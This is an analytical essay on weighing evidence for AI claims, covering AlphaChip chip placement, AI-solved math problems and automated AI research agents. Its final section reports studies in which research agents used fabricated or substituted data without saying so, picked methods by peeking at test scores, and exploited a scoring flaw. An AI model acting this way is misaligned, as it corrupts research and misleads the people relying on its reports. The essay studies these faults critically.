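In chip design, outsiders can't examine the best evidence for an AI system. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory units, and many more small components. Engineers have to place the macros so that the wires are short and signals arrive on time. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues wrote in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) that this took engineers months of intense effort. Their AI system at Google, later named AlphaChip, took less than six hours, and they reported that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts on every key measure.

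AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a score. It places the macros one at a time and receives its score after placing the last one. Fully evaluating every layout would take too long, so the score is a proxy that combines estimates of wire length, crowding and congestion.

Critics argued that older methods would have done better. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested Google's released code against several alternatives. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined their results with those of an unpublished internal Google study. He concluded that Google's method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a 1980s technique that makes random changes to a layout and, as it runs, becomes less likely to keep changes that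 make the layout worse.

Communications of the ACM reports that Markov also cited running times: 32.31 hours for Google's method, 12.5 hours for simulated annealing, and three minutes for a tool from the software company Cadence.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that Cheng and colleagues had not tested the method in the 2021 paper. Cheng and colleagues had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip first practises on other chip blocks. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* presents this ability to learn from experience as AlphaChip's main difference from earlier approaches. In Google's own test on Ariane, a public processor design, a version without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained version achieved in six.

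Goldie and colleagues also complained that the critics had stopped training too early and had used too little computing power, with 8 GPUs instead of 16 and 26 of the programs that try out layouts and collect experience instead of 512. They also objected that the critics had used designs for older 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google's chips used processes below 7 nanometres. If these complaints were right, the critics' comparison was unfair to the new method, which is the opposite of the problem a weak baseline creates.

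Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he did not disclose that he had co-written the unpublished Google study. Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs Google claimed to have beaten. *Nature* investigated the 2021 paper and let it stand, publishing an addendum in September 2024. Markov still maintained that "none of the major concerns" had been addressed, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

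### A second test, with pre-training

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) have since revised their work to answer these complaints, and a journal accepted the new version, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025. They started from a pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, increased the number of experience collectors to 256, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs for 7-nanometre processes.

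They also improved simulated annealing. Eighty copies now run at once, and at regular intervals the eight best layouts replace all the others. The team tested three designs in each of three manufacturing processes. The table shows one of these nine cases, a processor called BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process. Timing shortfall is the total amount by which signals arrive late.

| Method | Wire (metres) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Running time (hours) |
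|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip without pre-training | 47.8 | 1,203 | 56.8 |
| AlphaChip with pre-training | 33.2 | 1,487 | 64.0 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 3,013 | 11.2 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 322 | under 12 |
| Cadence's tool | 23.1 | 356 | 0.3 |

BlackParrot was a hard case for AlphaChip, but the Cadence tool used less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in all nine cases and had a smaller timing shortfall in six. Human experts also did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases that involved the two larger designs. They took less than 12 hours for each design, whereas Google's figure was months. That figure may include rounds of redesign while the rest of a chip changes, in which case it can't fairly be compared with either 12 hours or six hours.

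The comparison with simulated annealing was closer. Annealing used less wire in seven of the nine cases and had a better surrogate score in six. AlphaChip had better timing in more than half of the cases, though some of these wins may be luck. On Ariane in a 7-nanometre process, for example, AlphaChip's timing shortfall was 105 nanoseconds and annealing's was 141. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the annealing ten times from different random starting points, 141 was the worst result and the average was 94.

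Annealing used much less computation than AlphaChip. If one GPU counts as ten ordinary processors, as in Google's analysis, pre-trained AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours on the BlackParrot case in the table, while annealing used about 900 and the Cadence tool fewer than three.

Google's complaint about pre-training was partly right. Cheng and colleagues found that on small designs, AlphaChip took about as long to reach a good layout with pre-training as without it. But on BlackParrot, pre-training cut the amount of wire by 31%, and on a much larger version of Ariane, with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn without pre-training. Annealing still produced a layout of that larger Ariane with 12% less wire than AlphaChip's, in 10 hours instead of 189.

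Goldie and colleagues had also objected that the commercial software in the first test came out years after their method. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions of the Cadence tool on the 7-nanometre Ariane. The 2019 version's layout used 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's, but its timing shortfall was larger.

### What neither side has shown

The second test still used 8 GPUs and 256 collectors, half of what Google used in 2021. Cheng and colleagues argue that more collectors would only make training faster, and they cite a 2022 paper in which AlphaChip's developers recommend a setup with 8 GPUs. On Google's version of Ariane, they got a slightly better surrogate score than Google had published. This suggests that they ran the program properly, but it doesn't show how AlphaChip would do on larger designs with Google's full resources.

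The test also doesn't show how well AlphaChip works for a company that pre-trains it on its own earlier chips. Google pre-trained the released model on 20 blocks from its AI chips, called TPUs, and the public designs may be too different for that training to help much. Cheng and colleagues tried pre-training AlphaChip on variants of the test designs, but the results were worse than with Google's model, and training failed when they used a wider range of variants. The cause could be the method, the published instructions or the amount of computing.

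Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip is an internal study from May 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. The comparison was well designed and had a strong baseline, and the second result is unlikely to be due to luck. But outsiders can't check the study, because the designs are secret and the software licences forbid Google to publish comparisons with the tools.

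Google has also used AlphaChip's layouts in its TPU chips, with 10 in one generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would never put inferior layouts into a multi-billion-dollar project to support a research paper. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful, but weaker evidence that it is better on average, because engineers can use its layout for the blocks where it is better and another layout elsewhere.

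The surrogate score is also in doubt. Cheng and colleagues compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design and found that the score correlated at 0.40 with final wire length, but at less than 0.1 with two measures of timing. They included only layouts with good scores, which tends to weaken a correlation, so the score may still be useful for separating good layouts from bad ones. It seems much less useful for predicting which of several good layouts will make the fastest chip.

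Both sides' results could be correct. AlphaChip may beat the commercial tools of 2020 on TPU blocks after pre-training on similar ones, and still lose to them on unfamiliar public designs. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study in which anyone outside Google had reproduced the 2021 claims. Madden, another critic, told Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public tests itself. To settle the matter, Google would need to run AlphaChip, with its own pre-training and as much computing as it liked, on designs that were not in the training data, while independent engineers ran the best commercial tools on the same designs.

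## Solved problems in mathematics and the count of attempts

AI should be easier to test in mathematics than in chip design, because experts can check a proof without seeing anyone's secret designs. A problem that is still open after fifty years also seems to provide a clear baseline, since every older method has failed on it. But readers can't tell from a correct proof how many other problems the AI failed to solve, and in the best-known case of 2025 the problems were not open.

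### Ten solutions already in print

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and posed many problems. Many of these are conjectures, statements that someone suspects are true but hasn't proved. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that lists the problems and labels each one open or solved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had reported the finds before Weil, had written only that the problems were "listed as open".

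According to OpenAI's later account, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), an "open" problem is in practice one for which at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found it. At the end of that month, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems were open in this sense. Anyone who takes "open" to mean "never solved" is therefore comparing the AI with the results of a web search, which is a weak baseline.

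Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had simply scraped answers off the internet. That is a little harsh. Erdős scattered his problems across many disorganised sources, and GPT-5 found solutions that the person who runs the site had missed. This was useful, though it was not what Weil had claimed.

Counting label changes is no better as a measure of progress. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month. Some of those had old solutions too. The number of problems marked solved then rose from about 420 at the end of October 2025 to 483 three months later, or about 21 a month. This roughly fourfold increase may not reflect faster progress, because the October episode had brought far more people to the site, Bloom was still adding problems, and people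 were still finding old solutions.

Newer lists of open problems also include some that were already solved. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection for testing AI, removed one problem after finding that the answer was already in the literature.

### Seven hundred problems, five new answers

Google DeepMind ran a much more informative test on the same website. Over one week in December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues tried an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia wrote answers, checked them, and discarded those it judged wrong. Human mathematicians graded the rest, and the team published how many answers remained after each stage.

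| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |
| New, and settling the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

The count fell from 63 to 13 because fifty answers were valid proofs of something Erdős had not meant to ask. Sometimes a copying error had made the problem too easy. More often, Aletheia had not been given the site's definitions, so it used another legitimate meaning of a technical term. For problem 75, the site had copied Erdős's wording accurately, but Erdős himself had misstated the problem.

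Of the 13 remaining answers, five pointed to solutions already in print. Three more were proofs that Aletheia seemed to have worked out itself, but the team then found them in the literature. For instance, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled Problem 1089, though its authors apparently didn't realise that they had answered Erdős. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection contest for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning for signs of copying and found none, but it could still have absorbed these solutions in training.

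A less careful company could have announced 63 correct solutions to open Erdős problems. Feng and colleagues reported all the figures prominently on the advice of Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who also set up a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems. Their count of new solutions was once nine, but it fell to five as the team searched further and asked outside experts. They say that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of an exercise for graduate students. They expect that people had solved some or all of these five problems years ago and not bothered to publish. They think the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were hard.

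Even with every stage published, the success rate is hard to state. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns that 13 out of 700 is not a rate of successful proof, because the 13 include both proofs and solutions found in the literature, and the 700 problems were counted as open based on the website's labels, which may be wrong. Five out of 700 avoids that mixing but still depends on the labels. It may also be too low, because no person reviewed the 488 problems for which Aletheia's own check passed no answer.

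Mathematicians in the run had to deal with 212 answers to get five new results, or about 42 for each. The longest and hardest part was finding out whether the correct answers were new. Feng and colleagues point out that people who say AI is accelerating science tend to present only the cases in which it was faster than a person, and leave out the hours that experts spend on wrong answers, subtle errors and searches for earlier solutions. The team is still optimistic that the balance will improve.

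### A numerator without a denominator

Tao returned to the subject in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, saying that "successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He also complained that companies often don't disclose what their attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped the AI, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

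The complaint applies to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), which presented ten new results on problems that mathematicians cared about. It gave a cost of roughly $2,000 for the tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read this as a price per problem and remarked that there was no word on how many problems had used up $2,000 without being solved. Someone replying on the website Understanding AI guessed that between 1% and 5% of attempts had succeeded. If that is right and the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost between $40,000 and $200,000 with the failures included. That may still be cheap for a result that mathematicians had sought for a decade.

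Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom, who runs the Erdős site, built a test in which the number of attempts is always known. Bloom went through the 652 problems still open in August 2026 and picked those he thought most interesting and difficult, which gave 68 conjectures. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

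OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and four other leading models settled none. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's 3% success rate is about 1% to 10% (Wilson's method). Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because the attempt cost $405. A company choosing its own headline would surely have led with that result, since the conjecture was the oldest on the list. Erdős posed it in 1931, at the age of 18, and called it perhaps his first serious problem.

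The researchers then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and reported those too. This raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five and the total cost from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. The first two solutions cost about $10,000 each, and the next three cost about $67,000 each, or a little less because some of the extra money went on solving the first two again.

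The repeated attempts also show that the outcome depends much more on the problem than on luck. Astra solved one of the first two conjectures in all six attempts at it and the other in all four. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the conjectures it never solved. An average success rate of 3% is therefore a poor guide to any particular conjecture, since Astra will almost certainly solve some and has little chance with most.

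This test is probably harsh on AI. Bloom chose the 68 problems from those left after other AI systems had been through the list. That excluded three well-known Erdős problems that AI had already solved, including the unit distance conjecture, a geometry question that had been open for 80 years. Bloom has often criticised the use of his site as a benchmark, since many of the problems that AI solved there were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar methods, but he calls those three a watershed. Requiring everything to be written in Lean also lowers the score, because a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it.

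Other researchers have also reported how many problems they attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a run by Tsoukalas and colleagues over 353 statements drawn from the Erdős problems. It settled nine, but some were variants or parts of a problem, and only four whole problems were clearly resolved. *Bolzano* (2026) describes an AI system that takes open questions from research papers and tries to answer them. In 3,800 attempts it found a few hundred solutions, which the team sent to the source papers' authors. Some of those authors plan to include the results in revised versions, which is a good sign that the questions were real.

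The First Proof project avoids mislabelled problems. Mathematicians contribute problems that they have solved but never published, so the answers exist and the AI can't have read them. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that at least one of the four AI systems taking part earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems in the second round, which 30 mathematicians graded. This is a best-of-four result, so a person using only one of the systems should expect fewer passes.

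### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems in mathematics and computer science. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The ten results of August, two months earlier, had come without such a figure.

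Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but the 372 include partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 and a solution of special cases for another 27%. Counting only the full solutions leaves about 234 problems, or 5.9% of the 4,000.

Errors have hardly changed the count so far. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Even if each had been the only paper on its problem, the rate would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2%. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

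Computer checking gives further protection. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, and the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean, put the share at about 45% of the papers in November. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the one mathematicians had been asking about. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed this for the collection. In DeepMind's run, 50 of the 63 valid answers didn't address the intended question. The danger is smaller for famous problems with a settled wording. In the most celebrated paper of the release, the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition in Lean's standard library.

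That paper concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that all the interesting zeros lie on one line in the middle of a strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin region at the strip's edges, which narrows farther up the strip. The model excluded them from a quarter of the strip. Tim Santens, a mathematician who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction".

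Almost all the results in the release came from one AI agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), and Leech and colleagues estimate that each took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI says that the zeta result did not come from this standard procedure, so it isn't an example of what one prompt and a few hundred dollars of computing can produce. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the standard procedure cost about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress.

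The 9.3% is the share of problems selected by OpenAI on which one model, usually with a single prompt, made progress that the company thought worth releasing. It isn't an estimate of the share of all open problems the model could solve, because it depends on how OpenAI picked the 4,000. A list with more easy problems would have given a higher rate. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a rate of 45%. The rate could have fallen without the model getting worse, since OpenAI may have moved on to harder problems.

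For the same reason, nobody should line up the published rates and read them as a trend.

| Run | What the AI tried | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 Erdős problems marked open | 5 new answers, 3 of them partial | 0.7% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 statements from Erdős problems | 9 statements settled | 2.5% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 hard Erdős conjectures | 2 settled by the best model | 3% |
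| *Bolzano* | 3,800 attempts on questions in papers | a few hundred solutions | perhaps 5% to 10% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 problems | 372 solved or advanced | 9.3% |
| First Proof, second round | 10 solved but unpublished problems | 7 passed by at least one system | 70% |

OpenAI's rate is 13 times DeepMind's rate from ten months earlier, but the two used different problems, graders and definitions of success. The table's best evidence of improvement is the third row, where five models tried the same conjectures under the same rules and only the newest solved any. Two conjectures alone would be weak evidence, but Astra went on to solve both every time it tried.

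A count of failed attempts can also go out of date. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) mentions an attempt by Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic published in August 2026. A tally made then would have counted it as a failure. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude models that the company had not released. Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It means, roughly, that a quantity called the permanent can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, although the closely related determinant can.

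### The hundred most-discussed problems

Researchers can't measure how fast mathematics is advancing by counting announcements, because they hear mainly about successes. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects claims that AI has solved open problems, and presents its table as evidence of the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, says that the number of new papers had doubled in some areas in under a year, but that their value is hard to judge. It suggests counting the problems solved from pre-existing lists, such as Hilbert's, and calls even this measure crude.

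In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) applied this idea on a larger scale, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

This design avoids most of the faults in the earlier claims. A rule determined which problems were included, so nobody could add one because an AI had solved it or drop one because every AI had failed. The denominator is 100 whether or not anyone tried a given problem. Mathematicians had written about these problems repeatedly without solving them, so they are much less likely than an obscure question on Bloom's site to have an old answer in a forgotten paper. The same count for earlier years also supplies a baseline. Thirty-two in six months is a pace of 64 a year, which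 is 16 times the record and, since people had resolved at most 31 in the 34 years before, at least 70 times the average.

A count of mentions has weaknesses. Solving a problem draws attention to it, so newly solved problems would move up the ranking if it included papers from the past six months. Survivorship could also distort the comparison with the past. A problem solved in 1995 had few years to collect mentions as an open problem, while the Riemann hypothesis kept collecting them until 2026, so some successes of earlier decades may have dropped off the list. But even if people had resolved three times as many problems of this standing as were counted, about 93 in 34 years, the recent pace would still be more than 20 times theirs.

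Problems on such a list may also overlap, so that one proof settles several of them. Adamczewski and Bloom picked problems that don't obviously imply one another, partly to avoid double counting. Some proofs may also turn out to be wrong, and errors could come in clusters when proofs depend on one another. OpenAI's October solution to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If a third of the 32 were duplicates or mistakes, 21 would remain, which is five times the old record for a full year.

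The choice of ranking seems to matter less than one might fear, since two quite different lists both show many important problems being solved within months. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) orders problems by importance instead of fame, using language models that compare them in pairs. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 of those 500, though the count may include special cases, and the judges were AI models, some of them OpenAI's.

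A more serious limitation is that the list fixes which problems the analyst counts but not which problems companies try to solve. Companies have good reason to try famous problems, so they have probably used far more computing power on the 100 most-discussed problems than on ordinary research questions. Thirty-two per cent is a fair measure of progress on famous problems, but it would overstate progress on the obscure questions that most mathematicians spend their time on.

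The pace can't last, either. At 32 problems every six months, the other 68 would be solved in about 13 months. djbinder also chose to count these six months because they were the most remarkable in the record. A forecaster can use the figure as evidence that AI became able to do something new in 2026, but not as a yearly rate to extend into the 2030s.

The same data help to test a popular explanation of AI's success. Schneier argued in August that AI results in mathematics generally fall into two groups, counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. A counterexample can be a single object that a long search finds by chance, so if AI's results were mostly counterexamples, they would show less about its ability to build long arguments. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results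 and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues also found about a fifth, 78 out of 372, for OpenAI's release. The two samples overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, but neither supports the idea that AI's results are mostly counterexamples.

Results labeled "counterexamples" can involve very different kinds of work. Astra disproved one Erdős conjecture about infinite networks by showing that a certain kind of network can't exist, which required a general argument about every network that is nearly of a simple type. This would count as a disproof in a tally, although the work resembles an ordinary proof.

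Schneier's second group is harder to test, because most human proofs also apply known techniques to new problems. Roman Sauer, another respondent in Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Both solutions count as reapplied techniques under Schneier's definition, but Sauer called them "deeply creative".

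### What a solved problem is worth

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. Collas (2026) takes a similar position and quotes the geometer William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that "what we are producing is human understanding".

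In drug-trial terms, a solved problem is a surrogate endpoint for mathematical understanding. It used to be an excellent one, because to prove a hard theorem people had to understand something nobody had understood before, and they usually taught it to others afterwards. An AI can prove a theorem without anyone learning why it is true. The number of solved problems may then rise sharply while understanding hardly improves, much as the heart drugs suppressed irregular beats without saving lives.

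Tao (2026) added that good open problems are scarce. Anyone can invent a problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most invented problems teach nothing because they connect to nothing else or are far too easy or too hard. He compares companies' use of the fruitful ones to a country running short of drinking water beside an ocean. In another passage, which Willison reproduces, Tao warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can start a rush to solve it first with AI. Mathematicians would then have a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. If they do, the count of solved problems could be high while progress slows in the parts of the field that depend on sharing.

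The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more welcoming in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He grants that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in those papers could do all sorts of new things with them, some of practical value. He also makes fun of the Association for Human Mathematics's complaint that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done", noting that nobody asked Ramanujan for his identities either.

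Aaronson replies that the value of the proofs depends on people studying them, so he and the medallists disagree less than it first appears. They differ on whether people will study them. There are some early signs that they will. While trying to follow Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture, Bloom recast the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. He has written informal explanations of all five of Astra's solutions, though he regards them as placeholders until experts prepare proper papers. But Bloom is one of the people best placed to read these proofs, and his explanations cover five of them, while OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a day.

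Solving problems is also only part of a mathematician's work. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. In every test described here, the questions came from people or the existing literature, so even a score of 100% on all of them would not show how well a system chooses what to work on. That choice matters at least as much in fields where no proof checker can verify answers, including AI research.

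A better measure would be whether mathematicians later use the new ideas. The zeta result had led to one follow-up paper by the time Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. Four other papers in the release cite it, but OpenAI's model wrote those.

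## AI systems that run and report their own research

Several AI systems now propose an experiment, run it, judge the outcome and write a paper about it, so the system that produces the results also decides which to report. A program can check a proof, but most experiments have no comparable check. Most of these systems study machine learning, where experiments run entirely on computers, so they are an early, small-scale form of automated AI R&D.

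### Where the choosing happens

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers, is one of the best documented systems of this kind. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model proposes ideas, searches the literature and discards any idea that closely resembles published work. The system then writes and runs code for an experiment. It explores many attempts in parallel, repairing some that crash and refining some that work.

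The system works in four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and a check of which components matter. At the end of each stage, a language model picks one attempt to build on. The system then writes the paper, and selection effects can arise at every step.

| Step | What the system or its users choose | What drops out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Which ideas to pursue | Ideas that looked unpromising or already published |
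| Run | Which data to use and which attempts to continue | Crashed and abandoned attempts |
| Score | Which measures to report | Measures that looked worse |
| Choose | One attempt per stage | The other attempts |
| Write up | Which finished paper to submit | Papers from other runs |

Human researchers make the same choices, but an automated system can make far more of them in a day, and nobody may be watching.

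### Four faults and an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested the second version of the AI Scientist and a similar system called Agent Laboratory. They looked for four faults: choosing easy datasets, letting test answers leak into training, reporting only the most flattering measure, and trying several methods on the test data but reporting only the best.

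Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the AI systems could not have seen the answers in their training data. A method had to accept or reject strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as one requiring exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. They controlled how hard the task was and knew the best score a method could legitimately get.

To test for the first fault, the researchers offered each system 20 datasets under meaningless names, each with the best score of an earlier method, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The order was random, so this was careless but did not favour easy datasets. The AI Scientist leaned towards easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices when it could see the earlier scores, compared with 18% when it could not. But it chose before running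 anything, so it was not picking datasets on which its own method had done well. Easy datasets also have higher earlier scores, which are harder to beat.

To test the AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory for leakage, researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test labels. In 20 runs, the AI Scientist reported three scores of 100% and one of 97%. It had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, which explained the high scores without leakage. Its papers sometimes failed to mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk about the project, Kasirzadeh said that the systems peeked at test data, but the project's paper reports that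 neither did.

Luo and colleagues also found no evidence that the systems deliberately picked measures that made their results look better. The researchers defined two equally sensible measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one came out lower. In all 20 runs, Agent Laboratory reported only the measure that its instructions listed first, including the ten runs in which that measure was lower. The AI Scientist often reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and substituted something else.

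### Choosing by test score

The fourth fault was the clearest. Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a method on the first, use the second (the validation data) to choose between methods, and save the third (the test data) for one final test. If they use the test data to choose, the score they report for the winner tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse.

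Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects, each with five candidate methods that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They asked each system to choose the most promising candidate, ten times per project. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on the training and validation data had the worst test score, and asked again. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates as before.

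| Candidate's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist, original scores | AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Middle three | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist never chose the worst candidate with the original scores, but chose it about half the time when the scores were reversed. The 200 choices in each column come from only 20 projects, but a shift this large is very unlikely to be luck. The reversed scores were artificial. A researcher should not see the test scores before choosing, though a careful person who had seen them might also distrust a method that did well in validation and badly in the test.

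The experiment shows that the systems use test scores to choose methods, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates their results. For a rough estimate, suppose a system tests five methods on 1,000 examples, and each method would get 70% of new examples right. The best of the five scores will be about 1.7 percentage points too high on average. The best of a hundred would be 3.6 points too high. With 10,000 test examples, as in these projects, the best of five would be only about half a point too high. These figures assume independent errors, but methods tested on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation.

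A large test set limits how much choosing the best-scoring experiment inflates the result. The inflation might account for a claimed improvement of one point, but not one of 20 points. Repeating the chosen experiment, as the AI Scientist does, removes some of the luck in training, but the system needs fresh test data to deal with luck in the choice of test examples.

An automated search can also exploit a mistake in the scoring. In 2025 Sakana AI claimed that another of its systems had written much faster code for graphics processors, but the gains came from a flaw in the test, and the company withdrew the claim.

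### Reading the logs

All four faults can be invisible in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to look for each fault in 200 examples, half of them faulty. They had planted some of the faults. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the system's logs and code.

They therefore recommend that developers test their own systems for these faults and release complete logs and code, and that journals and conferences require both with any AI-generated paper. The logs clearly help, but even with them this auditor is not accurate enough to use alone, because it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a fault, it would flag about 35 of every 100 papers, and 27 of those would be sound.

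The study covers only machine learning and tests two systems, both running on 2025 models. Newer models may choose datasets more sensibly or follow instructions about data more closely. The simplest protection against the fourth fault is for developers to hide the test scores from whatever makes the choice, which doesn't depend on the model.

### One accepted paper

In 2025 the AI Scientist became known for a paper that passed peer review. Sakana AI's announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), says that people "merely" gave the system a broad topic and picked three papers to submit, but the technical report describes more human selection.

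In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report that their system produced about twenty ideas, then about twenty more after the team changed the instructions to get more practical ones. People picked three of the roughly forty ideas. The system ran each several times from different random starting points, and each run produced a complete manuscript. People read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea. Yamada and colleagues don't say how many manuscripts the system produced in total.

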